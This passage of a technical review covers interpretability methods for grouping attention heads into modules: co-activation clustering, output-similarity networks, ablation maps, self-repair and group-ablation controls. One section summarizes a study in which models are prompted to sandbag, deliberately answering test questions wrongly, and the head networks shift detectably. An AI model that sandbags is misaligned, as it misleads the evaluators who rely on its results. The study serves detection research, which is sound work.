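| OLMo 1B | 0.183 | 0.199 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.202 | 0.350 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.193 | 0.006 |

These values are low. Even the best is about the same as the ARI of 0.32 that resulted from putting one of the six nodes on the wrong side in the graph of two triangles. The true agreement is probably a little lower, because each value is the best of five attempts. One could correct for this by shuffling the labels among the heads many times and taking the best of five each time.

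One of Xu's checks suggests how much keeping only the highest ARI can affect the result. For OLMoE on natural text, Xu randomly split the 2,000 texts into four groups, clustered the heads separately in each, and kept the highest of the four ARIs. Over ten random splits, the highest ARI averaged 0.085 and reached 0.151, while the ARI for all the texts together was 0.006.

Xu ran that check to test an explanation for OLMoE's failure. If different texts go to different experts, heads might work together differently on each kind of text, and the patterns would cancel out in the full sample. So Xu sorted the texts into four groups by which experts they used. In one group of 637 texts, the ARI rose to 0.191, higher than in any of the ten random splits. The other three groups stayed at 0.083 or below. Routing therefore seems to explain some of the missing structure, but only for about a third of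 the texts.

A low ARI doesn't necessarily mean the clusters are bad, because the labels are themselves a rough standard. In the cluster Xu selected for Pythia on natural text, six of the nine heads fit no template. These heads could share a behaviour that nobody has named or have nothing in common, and we can't tell which from the ARI.

More worryingly, clusters from synthetic texts and clusters from natural texts barely agreed for the same model, with an ARI between 0.00 and 0.15. Since the weights are identical, the clusters depend on the sample of texts as well as the model, and calling them the modules of Pythia or OLMo would be misleading.

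Part of this disagreement could be noise. Splitting one batch of texts in half and clustering each half would test this. If the halves agree well, the difference between synthetic and natural text is real, and if they don't, 2,000 texts are too few for a stable result. The synthetic texts are also an odd sample of the models' behaviour. OLMo 1B predicted the correct token on only 1% of them and Pythia 1B on about 4%, so clusters from this batch mostly describe heads during a task that the model is failing.

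### Heads that share an input but not a job

Heads that are active together may just be responding to the same kind of input, and the main error in reading these clusters is to assume that such heads work together. Program code, for instance, contains many brackets and repeated variable names, so a head that matches brackets and a head that continues repeated names could both be active on code and inactive on prose. In a sample that mixes code and prose, they would look closely connected even if neither used the other's output and they affected different predictions.

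The Ising model corrects for a shared cause only when that cause is one of the recorded heads. If two heads each follow the type of text 90% of the time, an Ising model fitted to them alone gives them a coupling of about 0.76, more than twice the average of 0.34 inside the tightest cluster in Xu's study.

That cluster consists of five heads in layer 0 of OLMo 1B, found on synthetic text. All five attend mainly to the current token, and their couplings to each other are 5.8 times as strong as their couplings to the rest of the model. But heads in layer 0 receive only the embeddings, so whatever makes these five focus at the same time must come from the input. They may still work together by adding to the same result. In Xu's ablations, removing this cluster or the other dense-model clusters did more harm than removing random heads, while removing the OLMoE cluster did not, a difference that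 co-activation alone could not have shown.

A shared cause can be as simple as token position. In the natural texts, Xu records attention at positions ranging from around the 20th token to the 255th. A head that spreads its attention widely has more tokens to spread it over at later positions, so its largest weight tends to be smaller there. Many unrelated heads could therefore switch from $+1$ to $-1$ together as the position increases. The synthetic texts don't have this problem, because Xu always records attention at the last token.

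Shuffling can directly test any suspected cause of the clusters. To test position, for example, researchers can group the texts by position and, within each group, shuffle each head's states among the texts separately. This preserves each head's dependence on position but destroys any other relationship between heads. If the shuffled data produce equally tight clusters, position is enough to explain them. The same test works for text type, the frequency of the current token, or whether that token has occurred before.

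The opposite error is also possible, because heads can share a job without being active at the same time. A previous-token head works on all kinds of text, while an induction head has a useful target only when something repeats. Their states may be almost independent, even though induction needs both. A circuit whose heads work one after another at different token positions is especially easy to miss, since Xu's method uses only one position per text. Weight-based graphs are better at finding such links, like the one from head 4.11 to the induction heads in GPT-2 small.

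### Comparing what heads output

Attention weights show where a head reads but not what it copies. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) instead build their graph from the heads' outputs in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*. They use four models (Mistral-24B, Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-20B) and 400 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. For each question, they record every head's output at the last token before the answer. They record it before the head's output matrix writes it to the residual stream.

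Two heads' outputs can carry the same information in different coordinates, so comparing them number by number would be meaningless. Niyigaba and colleagues use singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). It first reduces each head's outputs to the $K$ directions that vary most across questions. It then finds the combination of directions in one head that correlates best with a combination in the other, then the next best pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. This gives $K$ correlations $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_K$, and the strength of the link is

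$$S_{ij} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{r=1}^{K} \ln\left(1 - \rho_r^2\right).$$

The formula gives strong correlations much more weight than moderate ones. A correlation of 0.9 adds 0.83 to the total, while one of 0.5 adds 0.14. If the outputs follow a normal distribution, $S_{ij}$ estimates the mutual information between the two heads.

This approach handles resting heads somewhat better than Xu's. A head that attends only to the first token outputs nearly the same vector each time, and subtracting the average removes that vector. But correlations ignore size, so whatever small variation remains counts as much as the large variation of a busy head. The links also don't measure communication. Two heads' outputs can be perfectly correlated even if the heads write to separate parts of the residual stream and no later head reads both.

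The next step keeps only the strongest 25% of head pairs, as unweighted links. Niyigaba and colleagues chose 25% by convention, because it is the midpoint of the range that most brain-network studies use, and not for a reason specific to transformers. They also ranked heads by how much each head's connections to its own community change between two conditions, and the rankings stayed similar when they kept anywhere from 15% to 35% of pairs.

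The threshold leaves between 3% and 9% of heads with no links, and a community algorithm would put each of these in a community by itself. To avoid this, Niyigaba and colleagues find the communities in a second graph, built from the similarities before thresholding. It links two heads if either is among the other's most similar heads, so every head has at least one neighbour. They use the thresholded graph only to measure how well connected each community is. Using separate graphs for these two purposes is a good idea for any head graph, including those built from weights.

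Niyigaba and colleagues used this method to study sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. The model answered the same questions under two prompts, one asking for correct answers and one giving it a reason to answer wrongly. They identified the communities from honest answers to a separate set of 400 questions and kept them fixed. For each head, they divided the number of links to members of its own community by the number of other heads in the model, then averaged the result over heads.

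The average fell under sandbagging in all 16 comparisons, which covered the four models and four community algorithms (Louvain, Leiden, Infomap and spectral clustering). The drops ranged from 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points, which is larger than it looks because the average over all links, inside and outside communities, is fixed at 25%. For Mistral-24B with Louvain communities, the within-community share fell from 7.0% to 5.9%, meaning that 28% of the links were inside communities when the model was honest and 24% when it was sandbagging.

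Rewording the honest prompt changed the average by at most 0.24 points, so the effect isn't just due to different wording. In Mistral-24B and Qwen3-32B, asking for random answers or for a refusal also had much smaller effects than sandbagging. Two other measures of similarity between heads also showed a drop in all four models. The four algorithms divide the same heads using the same similarities, so the 16 comparisons aren't independent, and the result is better described as an effect in four models out of four.

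Because the density is fixed, both graphs have the same number of links, so a link lost inside a community has to reappear between two communities. The drop therefore means that similarity between heads has become less concentrated within the honest communities, though it may not have become weaker overall. The result still shows that a change of instructions can move the boundaries of functional groups while every weight stays the same.

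### Clustering by training history

Heads that end up with similar functions may also have developed in similar ways. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, tested this on a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. (This is George Wang, the third Wang in this account.) At many points during training, they estimated how complex each head was by making small random changes to its weights and measuring how much the model's loss rose:

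$$\hat{\lambda} = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell(w)] - \ell(w^*)\big),$$

where $\ell(w^*)$ is the loss with the current weights, the expectation is the average loss over the changed weights, $n$ is the number of text samples, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the sampling favours changes that keep the loss low. A low value means that the head's weights can change in many ways without affecting the loss, so a simple description is enough to specify what the head does.

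Each head then has a curve of complexity over training. K-means grouped the curves into clusters that matched the types Wang and colleagues had assigned from behaviour: previous-token heads, current-token heads, induction heads and "multigram" heads, which memorize common combinations of tokens. The match is much closer than for Xu's clusters, but the problem was far easier because the model had only two layers and very few types of head.

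Heads with similar curves have similar complexity and timing, but they may not share a function. The two induction heads in this model ended training with nearly identical values on ordinary text. When Wang and colleagues measured the loss on program code instead, one head had a clearly higher value, and ablating it mostly harmed predictions involving punctuation and special characters. Comparing curves on several kinds of text would therefore separate more heads than using a single curve. The estimates should also be treated with some caution, because the theory behind them assumes that the model has reached a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. Wang and colleagues trust the order of the values more than their exact size.

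Xu uses training history in larger models to rank heads rather than cluster them. At each checkpoint, Xu collects a head's outputs over many texts and computes their participation ratio, which is roughly the number of directions they spread over and equals 1 if they all lie along a single direction. The head's score is the ratio's excess over 1, added up over training, and it is high for heads whose outputs keep depending on the content of the text. In a model with 51 million parameters, trained six times from different random starts, this ranking picked out the heads that retrieved a code word from earlier in the text, even though these heads differed between runs. In models with about a billion parameters, the top-ranked heads are mostly general-purpose ones from layers 0 and 1, and finding the heads for a particular task requires the templates again.

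A clustering method could compare the whole curves of this ratio instead of their sums, and would take much less compute than perturbing the weights of every head. It would need many very early checkpoints, because the induction and previous-token heads formed within the first 0.3% to 2.1% of training in all three of the billion-parameter models Xu followed.

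## Mapping what each head does by ablating it

Two heads can behave alike and still do different jobs, so clustering heads by their activity doesn't show what each one contributes to the model's performance. Ablation tests this directly. Researchers remove each head in turn and measure how much worse the model does on several tasks. The results form a table with a row for each head and a column for each task.

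### Filling in the table

For GPT-2 small and five tasks, the map has 720 entries. Each one starts as the intact model's performance minus its performance without the head. These raw drops aren't comparable between columns, because tasks differ in difficulty and in how people score them. One remedy is to divide each drop by the intact model's lead over guessing:

$$d_{h,T} = \frac{P_T - P_T^{(-h)}}{P_T - P_T^{\text{chance}}}.$$

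A value of 0 means that removing head $h$ doesn't change performance on task $T$, and 1 means that performance falls to chance. A negative value means that performance improves.

Removing a single head is easy to get wrong. GPT-2's attention code joins the outputs of a layer's 12 heads, 64 numbers each, into one vector, then multiplies it by the output weights. Setting a head's 64 numbers to zero before this multiplication removes that head, but setting 64 numbers to zero afterwards removes part of the combined output of all 12 heads. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found the second version in existing code and compared the two on GPT-2 small. The two versions' damage scores for the 144 heads had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

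The choice of metric also matters. Huang asked the model to repeat sequences of four random words and to add two numbers between 1 and 20. The intact model got 99.5% of the copies right and none of the sums. Ablating a head therefore can't lower accuracy on the sums, and accuracy on the copies can fail to show the effect of ablating a head if the model becomes less confident but gives the same answers. The log-probability of the correct answer avoids both problems because it can always go up or down.

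By this measure, five heads stood out on the copying task. Huang chose them using half of the examples and tested them on the other half. In that test, removing one of the five lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.41 nats on average, which cuts the word's probability by about a third. Removing a random head from the same layers lowered the log-probability by an average of 0.05 nats.

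Calling these five the copying heads would still be a mistake, because three are in layer 0, where induction is impossible, and removing all five also hurt the sums. The extra damage to copying was 0.139 nats, which was suggestive ($p = 0.078$), but it shrank to 0.056 nats in a larger rerun ($p = 0.274$). Sums are also a poor comparison task because GPT-2 small can't add, so a change in the probability of the right answer is weak evidence of what addition requires.

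### What to put in place of the head

Researchers use several kinds of ablation, and each can count something as damage that has nothing to do with the head's job.

| Method | The head's output becomes | What it can wrongly count as damage | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | Loss of a constant that later layers expect | Work that other heads take over |
| Mean | Its average over many inputs | The effect of an average that no real input produces | A useful output that is the same on every input |
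| Resample | Its output on another input | Misleading information from that input | Information that both inputs share |
| Learned gate | A fraction of its normal output | The same as zero ablation, when the gate closes | Heads that others can replace |

Suppose we resample a name-mover head in the IOI circuit, replacing its output on a sentence about Mary with its output on a sentence about Anna. The head stops promoting "Mary" and starts promoting "Anna", and the measured damage includes both changes. If the second sentence is also about Mary, the ablation may remove almost nothing.

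Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place these methods on a single scale. They take pairs of statements that differ only in being true or false, and look at one component whose activation is $a$ on the current statement and $a'$ on its partner. With $m$ as the midpoint of the two, setting the activation to $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}.$$

A dose of 1 is the normal signal, 0 carries no information about whether the statement is true, and −1 is the partner's signal. If a component's activation were 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one, setting it to the midpoint, 4, would give a dose of 0. Setting it to zero would give a dose of −4 on the true statement, which is four times the partner's signal, and +4 on the false statement. Zero ablation is meant to remove the information, but here it would give the model an exaggerated "false"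 signal on both statements.

A mean over the whole dataset has a milder version of this problem, because the midpoint differs from pair to pair. Ahmad and colleagues worked mostly with individual neurons and other single directions. A whole head writes along many directions, so a single ablation could give each direction a different dose.

### Learning how much of each head to keep

*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) uses an optimizer to choose which heads to remove. Each head's output is multiplied by a gate between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the gates so that the model predicts a task's text as well as possible, while the model's weights stay fixed.

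If a head doesn't matter, its gate could end up at any value, so Nam and colleagues fit the gates twice more, once with a small push towards 1 and once with a small push towards 0. A head is facilitating if its gate stays open both times, interfering if its gate stays closed both times, and irrelevant if its gate moves with the push.

The experiments covered four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using ten random seeds for each task. The heads' roles changed a great deal between seeds. For questions about syntax, between 68% and 73% of heads were facilitating in at least one run, but at most 1.5% were facilitating in all ten. Roles were more consistent for mathematics, with 18% to 38% of heads facilitating in every run.

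Nam and colleagues conclude that these models contain several sets of heads, each sufficient for the task, and that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. If so, a map with one number per head and task leaves out this important dependence. However, the gates may exaggerate the effect, because the optimizer adjusts all the heads at once and can find combinations that work but that the ordinary model never uses.

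### Selectivity and double dissociation

To read a map, we need to separate heads that serve one task from heads that serve everything. A simple selectivity index for head $h$ and tasks $A$ and $B$ is

$$s_h = \frac{d_{h,A} - d_{h,B}}{|d_{h,A}| + |d_{h,B}|}.$$

It runs from 1, when only task $A$ suffers, to −1, when only task $B$ does. (Xu's selectivity score is different, since it describes where a head attends.) Here are four invented heads and two tasks:

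| Invented head | Damage to copying | Damage to rhyming | Selectivity index |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Q | 0.03 | 0.30 | −0.82 |
| R | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| S | 0.002 | 0 | 1 |

Ablating head R does the most damage, but head R is not specialized. Head S has a perfect specialization index, yet ablating it does almost no damage, so the index is only meaningful for heads whose ablation clearly does more damage than ablating random heads.

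Head P looks like a copying head, but copying might just be more fragile than rhyming, so that almost any damage to the model would harm it first. Head Q rules this out, because removing it harms rhyming but not copying. Together, the two results form a double dissociation, which is much better evidence of separate functions than either result alone.

When several heads contribute to the same skill, the result also depends on how many we remove. To avoid choosing a number, we can remove heads one at a time, starting with the most selective for copying, and plot the rhyming score against the copying score. If we rescale both scores to fall from 1 to 0, the area under the curve is 0.5 when the two skills decline together and 1 when copying disappears before rhyming declines at all. Removing heads in random order gives a baseline.

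Real models give mixed results. In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) split reasoning problems into 3,402 small questions, each labelled with one of eight functions, including retrieval (finding information in the prompt) and recalling stored facts. They trained a classifier to recognize the function from the heads' outputs, then suppressed the heads that contributed most to each label. The table shows the percentage of answers that stayed close to the intact model's answers.

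| Model | Suppressed heads | Retrieval | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Random | 75.3 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Retrieval | 38.2 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Recall | 71.2 | 30.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Random | 84.7 | 83.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Retrieval | 8.2 | 33.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Recall | 75.3 | 38.4 |

Qwen3-8B shows a double dissociation, but Llama3.1-8B doesn't, because its retrieval heads mattered even more for recall than its recall heads did. The separation is incomplete even in Qwen3-8B, where suppressing the retrieval heads lowered the recall score from 89.9 to 79.3 on a finer measure of answer similarity.

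The random heads matched the chosen ones in number but not in layer, so layer depth could explain some of the difference. The classifier may also pick heads that indicate the type of question without helping to answer it. In Llama3.2-3B, suppressing the supposed mathematics heads disturbed fewer answers to calculation questions than suppressing random heads did. *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (2025) repeats the design in models that also process images, and reports that suppressing the heads linked to a function impairs that function more than suppressing heads linked to another function.

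*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) looks at a narrower division, between heads that copy exact tokens and heads that copy meanings. In Llama-2-7b, mean-ablating the token-copying heads did not affect accuracy on a synonym task. In OLMo-2-7b, however, removing the meaning-copying heads also made the model worse at copying nonsense tokens, which suggests that the two groups overlap.

Nam and colleagues searched for a double dissociation by training one set of gates to make Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fail when it had to infer a task from examples but still succeed when it had instructions, and another set to do the reverse. Each set was trained on five word tasks and tested on a sixth. When the test was turning singular nouns into plurals, the gates that blocked instructions reduced accuracy with instructions from 98% to 0%, and accuracy with examples only from 98% to 92%. The gates that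 blocked learning from examples were much less selective, reducing accuracy with examples from 98% to 0% and accuracy with instructions from 98% to 21%. The two abilities therefore seem partly separable, to a degree that depends on the task.

### Five heads for each capability

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, give the clearest evidence for specialized heads across several capabilities. Testing the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B one by one would require 1,024 evaluations per task. Bair and colleagues instead remove a random set of heads each time and measure accuracy. They then fit

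$$y = \beta_0 + \Phi x + \varepsilon,$$

where $y$ lists the accuracies, $\Phi$ records which heads were missing each time, and $x$ contains one effect per head. The fitting method, lasso regression, sets most effects to zero. If only a few heads matter, as few as 100 evaluations can be enough to find some of them.

They then removed the five most important heads for each task. The table gives the fall in accuracy in percentage points. The last column shows the largest average fall on four general tests, across all the capabilities they studied.

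| Model | Mathematics | Code | Rhyming | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.8 | 6.9 | 32.7 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.8 | 10.4 | 20.1 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.6 | 11.7 | 18.3 | 2.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 31.7 | 49.0 | 17.4 | 1.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.5 | 34.9 | 27.7 | 3.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 23.3 | 36.0 | 30.1 | 2.6 |

These effects are large and selective. Heads chosen on one mathematics test also mattered on another. Two of the Llama-3.1-8B heads match ones that earlier researchers found attending to the two numbers in a sum, and removing just those two lowered accuracy on word problems by 35 points.

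Part of the selectivity comes from the procedure, though. Bair and colleagues had already taken out the heads that many tasks need, which they call universal heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the universal head 1.29 alone lowered the score by 81 points on mathematics, 63 on code and 38 on the general tests. Removing the five mathematics heads together lowered the mathematics score by less. So the model does have specialized heads, but they can't do the task without a few general ones.

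A head can also appear specialized because of a test's format. The general tests are all multiple-choice, while both code tests require a long written answer, so a head that supports long answers of any kind could look like a code head. This is less of a concern for mathematics, because removing the same heads reduced accuracy by 60 points on a multiple-choice arithmetic test. Bair and colleagues found a clear format effect in the two smaller Llama models. Removing one head lowered accuracy on two knowledge tests to the 25% expected from guessing, but hardly changed it on three other tests.

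Bair and colleagues also say that capabilities are more localized in larger models, but the evidence is weak. Among the Qwen models, the 14-billion-parameter one lost the least accuracy on mathematics, and the 3-billion-parameter one lost the most on code. Drops in percentage points also depend on how accurate each model was to begin with.

The regression has a more basic limitation. It assumes that the effects of removing several heads roughly add up, and often they don't.

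### How redundant heads hide each other

In 2019, Michel and colleagues removed heads from trained models. The same year, Voita and colleagues used learned masks with a penalty that encouraged the model to rely on fewer heads, as *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes. Both found that models could lose many heads with little effect on overall performance, so only a few heads seemed necessary. Those models were small by current standards, and Huang notes that a head a model can do without may still do something specific.

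Suppose a model's logit for the right answer is 3 higher than its logit for the wrong one, and this difference depends entirely on heads A and B.

| Arrangement | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each supplies half | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| B needs A's output | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Either one is enough | 0 | 0 | 3 |

A map made by ablating one head at a time would show both heads in the last row as useless, even though the model needs at least one of them to do the task. In the middle row, it would show each head as fully responsible. The entries therefore don't measure each head's share of a task, and adding them up can overstate or understate the heads' combined effect.

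The IOI circuit resembles the last row. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much GPT-2 small prefers the correct name to the other one. The intact model's preference was 2.57 logits, and removing all three name-mover heads reduced it only to 2.29. Eight backup heads made up for most of the loss, as their direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name-movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

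This kind of compensation, called self-repair, seems to affect induction as well. Wang mean-ablated the five heads in each model with the strongest induction behaviour. In GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large, this removed only 4.7% and 3.6% of the benefit of in-context copying, while the largest loss in any of the models was 63.7%. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports a similar difference between models for heads that help interpret ambiguous words. Ablating them hurt Pythia-14M about 30 times as much as Pythia-410M, which has 16 times as many heads. Redundancy could explain this, but so could a larger model dividing the same work among more heads.

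### Finding the backups

Gong and colleagues look for backups by ablating each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set $S$ of heads. The score of head $u$ is

$$\text{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - \mathcal{E}(u),$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change in the model's output when $u$ goes missing. A backup becomes more important once $S$ is gone, so its growth is positive. A head that matters equally in both cases scores zero, however important it is. In the invented example of two redundant heads, B would score zero in an ordinary map and highly after the removal of A.

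They tested whether this score would rank the eight known backup heads above GPT-2 small's other heads. The ranking reached 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.603 for ordinary one-at-a-time ablation. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths, the average was only 0.40, so the result depends on removing the name-movers and not just on disturbing the model.

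Next, they removed the name-movers and froze other heads at their normal outputs so those heads could not compensate. Freezing the eight known backups reduced the preference for the correct name by a further 0.57 logits. Freezing the eight heads with the highest growth reduced it by 0.90, which suggests that some heads besides the eight known backups also compensate.

The method worked less well on other circuits. In 11 of 12 tests, its scores agreed with the amount of repair each head did, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. It also depends on a good guess about which heads to remove first. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and trying all of them would still miss cases where any one of three heads is enough.

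### Whether self-repair is really repair

Self-repair can occur without the model detecting that a component is damaged. McGrath et al. (2023) found that later layers in Chinchilla 7B made up for damage to earlier ones, which they named the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024) traced some of the compensation to layer normalization. If removing a head makes the residual stream smaller, normalization scales up everything that remains. They attributed another part to a small number of MLP neurons and concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism.

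Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does have one. In their account, some components always push against a signal. When an ablation removes the signal, the push disappears with it, and the output partly recovers. They test this by changing the dose $\lambda$ gradually and measuring the contribution of each later component $r$:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the component counteracts the signal, and its contribution to the right answer rises steadily as the signal weakens. The contribution of a backup that switches on only after an ablation would instead stay flat and then jump.

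The measurements mostly fit straight lines. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 68 of the 81 directions tested had reliable slopes, 52 of them negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at intermediate doses reasonably well. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach also showed a linear pattern, all with negative slopes.

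This is a good explanation for at least part of self-repair, and it fits Gong and colleagues' data, where the backups already contributed 0.57 logits before any ablation and responded more as more name-movers were ablated. But the lines hold only while the signal stays within its natural range, and zero ablation often pushes it far outside that range. Ahmad and colleagues also chose the 81 directions because they write words related to truth and falsity, so the proportion of negative slopes may differ elsewhere.

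On either account, a small entry in the map doesn't show that a head does nothing. After the ablation, another head may take over its job, or a component that opposed it may have a weaker effect.

### Training a model that compensates less

If redundancy hides modules, a different training method might expose them. Kerce (2026), in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, trained a small model with six layers of six heads to predict the next token after every layer, not just the last one. With layers numbered from 0 to 5, the training loss was

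$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_5 + 0.1 \sum_{\ell=0}^{4} \frac{\ell+1}{6}\,\mathcal{L}_\ell.$$

The hope was that each layer would have to make progress of its own, leaving less room for later layers to duplicate its work. A control model had the same design and training text but used only the final loss, $\mathcal{L}_5$. Both models kept the token embedding in a separate stream that never changed. But according to Kerce's equations, every head reads the sum of the two streams, which is the ordinary residual stream. The control therefore differs from a standard transformer mainly in having a learned gate on each head's output.

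Kerce removed pairs of heads from the last layer and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer, in percentage points.

| Task | Cases | With per-layer supervision | Control | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalization | 8 | −11.4 | −2.1 | 5.4 |
| Gender of pronouns | 16 | −2.0 | −0.3 | 6.7 |
| Ambiguous pronouns | 50 | +1.15 | +0.05 | 23 |

This is the basis for the claim that per-layer supervision makes ablation effects 5 to 23 times larger. The 23 deserves little weight because removing the heads slightly improved the answers in both models, and it is the ratio of two effects whose confidence intervals both include zero. The other two ratios come from only 8 and 16 cases. A chart in the same paper gives different values for capitalization, −2.7 and −0.7, which would make the ratio about 4.

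Another problem with the comparison is that Kerce removed heads with the same numbers from both models. There is no reason to expect two separately trained models to put the same function in the same head, so the control may do its capitalization elsewhere. The heads were also in the last layer, followed only by the final MLP and normalization. No later head could compensate for their removal, so self-repair is not a very convincing explanation for the control's small effects.

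Kerce reports these effects without comparing how well the two models predict ordinary text, so it is unclear how much, if at all, prediction quality suffers. Training would also take more computation, because predicting from a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens takes far more multiplications than one of these small layers does. Making that prediction six times instead of once would roughly quadruple the multiplications per token during training. The relative increase would be much smaller in a model with wider layers.

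Even a perfect version of this experiment would not show whether ordinary models contain hidden modules, because per-layer supervision changes what the model learns and could create modules that the control never had. Ablating groups of heads in ordinary models gives better evidence. In the IOI circuit, removing the backups along with the name-movers revealed a dependence that single ablations had mostly hidden, so at least some weak effects come from hidden functions. If removing all the plausible substitutes together still does no more harm than removing matched random heads, the module is more likely missing than hidden.

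## Testing a proposed module by ablating all of it

When heads can compensate for each other, the natural way to test a proposed module is to remove all of its heads at once. Removing any 30 heads might harm a model, so researchers compare the damage with that from removing random groups of the same size. Wang and Xu both ran this test on groups they had found without ablating anything.

### The protocol

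A sound test has five steps:

1. Write down the list of heads before measuring any damage, and test it on inputs that played no part in choosing it.
2. Ablate the whole group in a single run of the model.
3. Do the same with many random groups that have the same number of heads in each layer.
4. Measure the damage in several ways, such as loss and accuracy, and decide in advance which direction counts as damage.
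5. Repeat the measurements on tasks that the group should not affect.

Without the first step, a researcher could try ablating many groups and report the one whose removal happened to do the most harm. Matching by layer matters because every later layer can read what early heads write, so ablating a group from layers 0 and 1 may do more damage than ablating a scattered group just because of its position. The last step distinguishes a module for one skill from a group of heads that the model needs for everything.

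Even a clean pass shows only that the model needs these heads for the task. Quirke (2026), in *Ablation-Reversible Heads Don't Transfer*, studied heads that met three conditions: the behaviour needed them, they encoded the relevant information linearly, and restoring them after ablation brought the behaviour back. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, copying the activations of such heads into a different prompt routinely failed to transfer the computation. A group of heads that normally does the task could also fail the test, because another group could take over when it is ablated. Nam and colleagues found several sets of heads that were each sufficient for the same task.

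### Wang's induction community

Wang tested the community of 30 heads in GPT-2 small that contains all five induction heads. Wang used mean ablation on 32 prompts of repeated random tokens and measured how much of the benefit of copying disappeared. Each group was compared with five random groups that matched its number of heads in each layer.

| Heads removed | Number | Rise in text loss (nats) | Copying lost | Median control | Highest control |
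|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole community | 30 | 0.51 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 4.9% |
| Five induction heads | 5 | 0.09 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Head 4.11 and the other 24 | 25 | 0.31 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1 | 0.03 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| The other 24 heads | 24 | 0.21 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 36.1% |

Without the community, GPT-2 small almost stopped copying. Its loss on the repeated tokens rose from 0.21 to 11.76 nats, close to its loss of 12.41 on the random tokens before them.

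Removing smaller groups of heads shows how they depend on each other. Removing only head 4.11 or only the other 24 heads did fairly little damage, but removing all 25 destroyed 72.9% of copying, far more than the sum of the two separate effects. This suggests that some of the 24 can do the work of head 4.11 when it is missing. By contrast, the effects of removing the induction heads and removing the other 25 add up to well over 94.7%. Wang attributes this overlap to redundancy, but we would also expect it if the induction heads need information from the 25 heads, since removing either group would then stop the same process.

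The copying row is less favourable to the community. Ablating the 24 heads removed 13.5% of copying, while ablating one of their five control groups removed 36.1%. That control group may have included some induction heads, since Wang's description does not rule them out.

### The missing control

The comparison between 94.7% and 1.9% makes the community look better than it should. Five induction heads that Wang had already identified from their behaviour account for 60.8% alone, so almost any group that contains them would beat 30 random heads. To find out whether the community's other heads add more than random heads would, we need to compare the community with those five induction heads plus 25 random heads.

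Wang's appendix doesn't include this control, which would ablate the induction heads together with 25 random heads. The closest result comes from ablating the community without its induction heads, which removed 72.9% of copying, against a median of 2.8% for its own controls. This is good evidence that the other 25 members matter for induction. If ablating 25 random heads did as little damage alongside the induction heads as it does alone, the missing control would remove about 64% of copying, about 31 percentage points less than ablating the whole community. But random heads could matter more once the induction heads are gone, because some of them may be backups, so this estimate can't replace running the control.

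We also can't tell how selective the damage is. The loss on ordinary text rose by 0.51 nats, which cuts the typical probability of the correct token by about 40%. Some of this rise is expected, since ordinary text contains repeated names and phrases. But Wang doesn't report the rise in text loss for the controls in this experiment, so we don't know whether removing 30 random heads would raise the loss as much. Wang also didn't test the community on a separate skill or ablate the other four communities.

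A module made only of heads also leaves out the MLPs. Wang ranked GPT-2 small's neurons by how strongly their output weights connect to the five induction heads, then ablated the top 1,000, or 2.7% of all neurons. This removed 19.5% of copying, while ablating matched random neurons removed a median of 0.1%. Text loss rose by 0.11 nats, compared with 0.05 for the controls. Ablating only the top 100 neurons had almost no effect, so induction seems to draw on many neurons outside the community, each contributing very little.

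### The same test in five other models

Wang repeated the ablation in five more models, each time choosing the community with the most induction heads. The table shows the share of copying lost. "Without them" means the community minus any of the five induction heads it contains.

| Model | Heads in community | Five induction heads | Without them | Whole community | Layer-matched controls | Controls from outside the community |
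|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
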